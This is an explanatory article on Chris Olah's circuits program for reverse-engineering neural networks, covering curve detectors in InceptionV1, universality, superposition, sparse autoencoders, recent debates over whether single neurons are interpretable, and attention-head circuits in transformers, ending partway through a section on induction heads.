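# The circuits program: Chris Olah's agenda for reverse-engineering neural networks

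## What did Chris Olah propose, and what did his team find in vision models?

The circuits program is research that tries to explain trained neural networks by examining their internal parts to work out the algorithms they have learned. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose its layout, but an automatic training process sets the numbers, so nobody writes the procedure the network ends up following. In 2018, Chris Olah, a Canadian machine-learning researcher, began looking for that procedure in the numbers. He worked at Google Brain, then on the Clarity team at OpenAI, and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, which applied the approach to language models. Part of the motive was safety, since people who can understand a model's workings might catch dangers that don't show in its behavior.

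The project grew out of attempts to see what the parts of an image classifier respond to. In 2017, Olah and colleagues at Google described feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step so that one chosen part of the network responds more and more strongly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined such images with measurements of how much each part contributed to a classification, and *Activation Atlas* (2019) arranged thousands of them into a map of what a network can represent. All three articles appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped found for research with interactive figures.

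Pictures of this kind don't show how the network comes to respond as it does. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* to find out by tracing individual neurons and their connections, even if it took thousands of hours. The essay opened a "thread" on Distill, a series of short exploratory articles that experts from neighboring fields could comment on.

### Neurons, weights and features

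Most of the team's examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one.

A neuron in such a network takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a learned number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

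$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming outputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a learned offset. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when $a$ is positive. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. InceptionV1 applies each neuron at every position in the image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, often five by five, with one weight for each relative position.

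Ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b serve as the running example. Each fires in response to a curved line or boundary with a radius of roughly 60 pixels in a particular orientation, which differs from neuron to neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "a curve that bulges to the upper left." Olah and colleagues hold that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In the simplest case the direction is a single neuron, as seems to be true of the curve detectors. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as the curve detectors, the simpler line and curve detectors that feed them, and the grids of weights in between. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces and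 the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues describe such neurons as a major obstacle.

### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as features. The third, known as universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

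Olah and colleagues call all of this speculative. They modeled their essay on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern cell theory, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of a view even if it might be false. Some researchers took meaningful neurons almost for granted, but others believed that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people cannot see, and that researchers who thought they had found neurons that track objects were mistaken.

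Interpretability in 2020 had no agreed standard of evidence for settling such a dispute, and the essay compares it to the fields that the historian Thomas Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm. Some researchers wanted benchmarks to score interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Both proposals measure usefulness, but Olah and colleagues wanted to test whether explanations were true. They proposed to study a network as biologists study an organism, by making claims about it that experiments could refute. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely and harder to test, but a circuit of a dozen features is small enough that anyone who understands it should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

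The drawback is limited scope, since a true statement about ten neurons is little help in working out what the classifier will do with a new photograph. The essay predicts that, with enough effort, statements about a model's behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits. It does not demonstrate this, and much of the program's later history depends on whether the prediction is right.

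### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

Curve detectors made a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for things like ears or faces, which many did not. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports most of the measurements.

Four of the arguments concern the neurons' behavior. Feature visualization produces curves every time, even when the procedure rewards variety among the images. The link between curves and firing is causal, because every pixel that differs from the initial noise is there because it made the neuron fire. The ImageNet photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves in the expected orientation. Artificial drawings of curves also excite them, whatever the color or brightness, with activations up to 24 standard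 deviations above the dataset average. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing as its neighbor in the family started.

To test the neuron labeled 3b:379 further, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. His labels matched the activations well. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the weak firings come from images without an obvious curve. A plain count of firings would make it look like a poor detector, so the team weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, as a rough measure of how much that level influences the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total.

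*Curve Detectors* attributes the remaining 45% to noise and labeling mistakes. When the team visualized which earlier neurons had made 3b:379 fire, they found that many of the images labeled as having no curves contained faint ones that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on one labeler and on the team's own visualizations. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes in a curve could change the activation by several standard deviations.

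The other three arguments concern wiring, and they set this work apart from earlier studies of single neurons. A five-by-five grid of weights links a simple curve detector in one layer to a full curve detector of the same orientation in the next. The positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore responds to smaller pieces of curve that run along the tangent at each point on its preferred curve. When the earlier detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative. For full curve detectors with other orientations, the whole pattern rotates to match. Neurons in later layers that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which is also consistent with the detectors' responding to curves.

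People can easily see patterns in a grid of 25 numbers, so the strongest evidence for the team's account of the algorithm came from rebuilding it by hand. Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights of a blank network according to that account, across five layers and hundreds of neurons. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared this network with InceptionV1 on artificial curves and found that the handmade neurons approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm is therefore enough to produce something close to the observed behavior. The natural neurons may also do more, since *Zoom In* acknowledges a long tail of small weights whose role nobody had worked out.

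The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Cammarata and his co-authors write that they understood the basics at first glance and spent the months working out the details and proving them. The ten neurons still left gaps in the range of orientations they covered. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found additional curve detectors by looking at combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

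### Frequency contrasts and dog heads

A person might have guessed that a vision system would detect curves, so the team wanted to know whether the method also worked on features nobody had anticipated. In layer mixed3a, just before the curve detectors, they found fifteen neurons that fire when fine detail fills one side of their field of view and smooth, slowly varying texture fills the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives typical triggers, such as a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background.

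The earlier neurons that feed these detectors fall into two groups, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to smooth texture. The fine-texture group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, while the smooth-texture group does the reverse. The spatial arrangement of these connections sets the detector's orientation. The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mostly to find the edges of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries, largely regardless of which side has the fine detail.

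Both examples lie close to the input, where neurons are easiest to understand. For a higher-level case, *Zoom In* turns to dogs, which are important for InceptionV1 because ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds that it must tell apart. Over three layers the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast. Both then excite a later neuron, which responds to a dog's head facing either way. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the network could have learned something cruder, such as a neuron that fires for any jumble of snout, fur and eyes. They also tried the test they had proposed. When they removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

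Researchers have studied the dog circuit far less closely than the curve circuit. *Zoom In* notes that more direct routes also lead from eyes and fur to the later head detectors, but it does not measure how much each route contributes.

### Patterns across the network

Some articles in the thread looked for motifs, which are patterns that recur across many circuits. One motif is equivariance, in which a network learns many rotated or otherwise transformed copies of one feature and connects them with correspondingly transformed weights, as in the curve family. This makes the circuits easier to study, because someone who understands one copy largely understands the rest. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) examined networks whose layers split into parallel branches and found that related neurons gather in the same branch. In the first layer of AlexNet, an influential classifier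 from 2012, black-and-white edge filters formed on one branch and color detectors on the other. All 30 curve-related features in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer are in the same one of its four branches, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, in its summary *Distill*. Another article described weight banding, a pattern of horizontal stripes in the final-layer weights of common vision models.

The team also studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions instead of sorting images into fixed categories. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found that some of its neurons respond to one concept in several forms. The best-known one fires for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in the human brain, including one that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her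 written name. Because CLIP mixed words and images in this way, it was easy to mislead. A paper label reading "iPod" on an apple could lead it to classify the apple as an iPod.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Universality matters most for whether the work is worth the effort. If it holds, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and reuse it on each new model. If it fails, they would have to start again with every model, and *Zoom In* suggests that they should then focus on a few important ones. The essay calls its evidence for universality anecdotal. The team had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different designs, and in some models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

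Later work on vision has mostly supported them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports these neurons in four architectures, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and finds the same two-part construction in several models. All of these were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, so their shared design might explain the similarity. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and learn which patches should exchange information. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer too, each tuned to a different angle and together covering the full range.

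Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if an artificial network predicted a feature that biologists then found in an animal brain. They added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported mouse cells that fit the description of these detectors fairly well, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to design images that should excite a given neuron while differing as much as possible from one another. When the same mice saw these images, the target neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to the single best image.

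Many of the cells had a divided field of view. One part responds to almost any patch of a preferred texture, and the other responds only to a fixed pattern. In about 77% of the neurons analyzed, the texture side preferred finer detail. Ding and colleagues compare these cells to the detectors in artificial networks and suggest that both serve to find the boundaries of objects. The match is partial, because the published account of InceptionV1's detectors doesn't mention a need for one fixed pattern. They also made the comparison after the fact, in the paper's discussion, and one co-author, Sophia Sanborn, had advised the *Zoom In* team on links with neuroscience. The finding is still the closest so far to the confirmation that Olah's team hoped for in the essay.

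In language models, a much smaller share of neurons recurs from one model to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random starting values. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the copies and looked for each neuron's best match in the other four. To account for chance, they subtracted the score of the best match found after randomly mixing the neurons in a layer. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed their threshold in the medium-sized model, and about 4% did in the small one, even though the copies shared a design and training data, which should make matches more likely.

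However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the few neurons that pass usually have a clear interpretation, such as firing when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that more than 80% of them remain universal from one stage of training to the next, and that removing them markedly worsens the model's predictions.

Olah's universality claim concerned features, which are directions, so a low count of matching neurons does not refute it. Two networks might represent the same property along different combinations of neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that they do, at least in a toy model and in Pythia-70m, a small language model, where features from two training runs match only after one set is rotated. On this view, universality holds in a weaker form. A catalogue of features could carry over from one model to another, but researchers would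 have to work out the rotation before they could find those features in the new model.

Researchers have had a similar argument about networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Work in 2023 appeared to show that such networks learn entirely different circuits for the same task, which seemed a clear counterexample. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the differences are superficial, because all the architectures it examined use the same class of geometric shapes to represent the numbers.

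The broadest test so far compares models without matching their neurons. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models, recorded which objects each model treated as similar, and broke those similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. They then scored each dimension by how reliably it reappeared in the other models. Human raters could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. The models' architecture, training data, size and performance did not explain which dimensions recurred.

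This supports the hope that the shared part of a network is also the part people can interpret. But Mahner and colleagues also found that the unshared dimensions contribute just as much to which objects a model represents as similar. Even a complete periodic table of universal features would therefore leave out much of what any particular model does.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, returned to InceptionV1 in *Structuring Sparsity* with a method that looks for groups of directions instead of single ones. They found that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curved surface in the network's activations, on which position corresponds to the properties of the curve. The ten neurons do what Olah's team said they do, but on this account they read the same surface at different points. Another network could contain the same surface and read it at other points, and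 comparing the two networks neuron by neuron would then miss much of what they have in common.

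## Do single neurons hold a network's concepts, or must they first be unmixed?

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to several unrelated features, rather than to some subtle shape that cats and cars share, because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing apparent in common.

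Neurons with several meanings make circuits hard to read, because a weight has a clear meaning only if the neurons at both ends have one. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to interpret, since wheels are evidence of a car. But if both neurons have five meanings, the weight stands for 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can examine them separately.

The team's explanation came from a different circuit. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. This surprised the researchers, because the network had already separated cars from everything else. They suggested that the mixing saves neurons, because later layers can use the overall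 pattern of activity to distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. They named this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions.

### Fitting five features into two numbers

A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper on which Olah was the senior author, built very small networks to find out when training exploits this. Each network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to restore the original:

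$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction assigned to one feature, so $Wx$ adds up the directions of the active features. Multiplying by $W^\top$ then measures how far that sum points along each feature's direction. A negative offset $b$ pushes small false readings below zero, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose a network has only two numbers to represent five features. The features' directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart, and pentagons are among the shapes that Elhage and colleagues found. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for features 144° apart. With a bias $b$ of −0.31, when one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, the output for the active feature is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The outputs for its neighbors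 are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two are negative, so ReLU sets them to 0. The output identifies the right feature but understates its value.

When two features 144° apart are active together, the output for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes 0. The inactive feature between them receives 0.31 from each, and the offset reduces this total of 0.62 to 0.31, so the network detects the absent feature and neither of the active ones.

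Superposition reduces the overall error only if such collisions are rare. With one feature active at a time, the pentagon's squared error is about 0.1, compared with an average of 0.6 for a network that stores two features perfectly and drops the other three. For the colliding pair, the pentagon's error is 2.1, slightly worse than if the network had output only zeros. Elhage and colleagues found that the change between storing fewer features perfectly and superposition is abrupt, like a phase change in physics. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

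The toy model shows that superposition can arise, but a neuron may have several meanings for another reason. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network could give its features perpendicular directions, which don't overlap, without lining them up with the neurons. Every neuron would then respond to several features even though the network had enough dimensions to keep them separate. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) also distinguishes superposition from composition, in which several neurons each represent a different property of a thing and together describe it. Both can look like one concept spread across many neurons.

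### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic first tried to prevent the mixing. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues changed the function that a language model's neurons apply to their inputs, so that strongly active neurons suppressed weaker ones. More neurons became interpretable, but the change seemed to hide other features instead of removing the superposition.

The alternative was to leave the model alone and unmix its activations afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations, $a$, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each dictionary feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

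$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

$$L = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every $f_i$ smaller and every column longer. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and nothing in the model under study determines its value.

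In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied dictionary learning to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to about 131,000 features and focused on one with 4,096. A rater scored features and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. One feature responded to Arabic script, for which the model had no dedicated neuron.

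*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each layer of the model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. The team trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The most famous feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but weaker evidence about how the model uses it at ordinary strengths.

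Larger dictionaries brought diminishing returns. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had around 12 million features in use, but they covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

The missing 35% of the variance also mattered. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a single layer's activations with the best available autoencoder's output made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires replacements at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Leo Gao broadly agreed with this way of measuring the loss. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the conversion into computing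 power is hard to do well and that autoencoders could be useful despite their errors.

Interpreting the features raises two further problems. Autoencoders can score well on common measures of interpretability even when trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Overlaps between features, like the 0.31 between neighbors on the pentagon, can also create apparent connections that have no useful function. Anthropic's team called these connections interference weights in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and traced much of its thinking about them to oddities in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Someone reading circuits from unmixed features would have to separate the real connections from these.

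In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested ways of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labeled examples. It worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built from a handful of autoencoder features did distinctly worse on these new kinds. Probes fitted to the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did distinctly worse on them, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test favored the probe in one respect, since researchers must know what to look for before they can fit a probe, while a sparse autoencoder may turn up things nobody thought of.

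### Did the team misread the car circuit?

All this effort rested on the belief that neurons were too mixed to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had been wrong about that. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

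Cammarata and Olah found the car circuit together in 2019. It was the only example of its kind in *Zoom In* and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. He now reports that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stores the car. If so, the original explanation fails, because storing a feature saves nothing unless a later layer retrieves it. Cammarata attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition. His claim about the car circuit can be checked, since it concerns particular weights in a particular model.

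Cammarata has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. The 2020 essay had ruled out this sort of shared feature. A V shape could explain the faces and the car fronts, but it is less clear how it would explain the furry legs.

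A larger experiment tested whether neurons mix unrelated things because the network has too few of them. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, the smallest versions should have had the most of it, but their neurons instead covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a bigger one had several for different kinds. This is strong evidence against the shortage explanation in this family of networks, provided that other people find the neurons as easy to interpret as Cammarata does.

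Neurons may still be less legible in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* tested AlexNet and found that explanations based on its neurons captured less of its behavior, and were harder for people to understand, than ones based on principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Cammarata's account allows for messy layers in poorly designed networks, but this means that legibility depends on the architecture, and future architectures may not have legible neurons.

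### What counts as one meaning?

Language models are the harder case, and here the answer depends partly on how researchers count. Neurons in many current models multiply two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, and $g$ and $u$ are lists of learned weights. The first factor works as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push the model in two opposite directions, which Cammarata calls its poles. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He counts the poles separately, so a neuron with one job on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side would count as two successes.

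His examples show how broadly "one job" can be defined. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and eventually also responded to "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as a single job with offshoots. A rater who saw only the texts that made the neuron fire might have called it polysemantic. A neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on where he sets the threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one thing, and he warns against relying on a single score. His percentages can't be compared directly with the median of 0 that neurons got in 2023, because the model, the tools and the standard all differ.

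In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, avoided part of this problem by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a neuron that fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The prompts are on unrelated subjects, but in both cases the neuron's contribution translates to "John." An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

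We can reasonably say this neuron has one meaning if we want to know what the model is about to write, but it has two if we want to know what the model has recognized in the text. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their effect on the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to see how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. So knowledge can be spread over many neurons without unrelated concepts being mixed together in each one.

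### How many neurons does a model use?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote as a companion to his essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

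Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because a rough idea of the topic is often enough to pass it. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic, but argue that most have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest.

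inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the pruning test on 23 open models. For each model, the pseudonymous team measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which don't use experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell:

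| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also found that the model Goodfire used looked sparser than it was, because Tigges and colleagues had left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not the 7.8% they reported. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens among experts, though inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

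The study shows that even if every neuron had a clear label, a complete explanation of one token could involve hundreds of thousands of them. Despite its title, it doesn't test whether neurons are readable, and the team plans to check Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate study. Explaining a particular behavior may take far fewer neurons. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits behind particular behaviors as sparse autoencoder features. This removes a major reason for accepting the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

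All these figures also depend on the text that researchers feed the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold up on gibberish, on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Unexpected behavior is most likely on inputs like these, so they matter more to safety than ordinary documents.

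### What neurons leave out

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. The 2022 toy model fits this view fairly well, since its features overlap in a compressed list of numbers with no neurons to process them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also studied the residual stream, so someone who wants to know what information the stream holds at a given point would still need that paper's dictionaries, even if neurons were readable.

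*Media Monitor* lists researchers' reactions, though not Olah's, and most were unpersuaded that the field's prospects had changed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

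In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on practical tasks much like those on which Google DeepMind had gotten disappointing results. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and unlike a sparse autoencoder, they needed no extra training.

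## Can the steps of a language model's computation be traced?

Even perfect labels for neurons would not show how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer. In InceptionV1, fixed weights connect each neuron to the next, so Olah's team could read a circuit directly from the weights. Most language models are transformers, whose neurons process one token at a time. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens, and how much they carry depends on the text.

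### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how to read attention heads from their weights. They describe a transformer in terms of its residual stream, which holds a list of numbers for each token that initially represents only the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream through one set of weights and adds its output through another, and a final set turns each list into a score for every possible next token. Because layers only add to the stream, multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between.

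If $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, an attention head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to token $j$ when it is working on token $i$, and softmax turns raw scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then adds $h(x)_i$ to the stream at token $i$. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only where the head attends, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it copies from there, so researchers can study the two halves separately. In a model with one layer, both halves reduce to tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

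$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

$W_E$ turns a token into its starting list of numbers, and $W_U$ turns the final list into a score for each possible next token. The QK (query-key) table shows how strongly any token attends to any other. The OV (output-value) table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers each possible next token's score.

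Elhage and colleagues studied models without neuron layers to keep the algebra manageable, although these layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A model that also lacks attention layers computes only $W_U W_E$, so it can only guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack."

One attention layer adds patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay," along with a characteristic error. The QK table lets both "in" and "at" attend to "keep," and the OV table makes "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay," so a head that has learned both phrases also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. Finding such an error by reading the weights demonstrates the method well, but each table has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues conclude that no algorithmic mystery remains in such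 a model, although it contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

With two layers, heads in the second can use what heads in the first have written. In the small models the team examined, this mainly produced what they named induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again:

1. At "Sally," a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of it, "Aunt," to Sally's residual stream.
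2. At the second "Aunt," a head in the second layer compares the current token with these records. It finds the match at "Sally" and attends there.
3. The second head's OV circuit copies what it finds, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

A single layer can't do this, because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens it compares, and "Sally" by itself contains no information about the word before it. Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated in the same order, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and found that the heads still attended to the right places.

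### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts, because they have more preceding text to use. This is one meaning of in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in models of any size. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, at many points in training, and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

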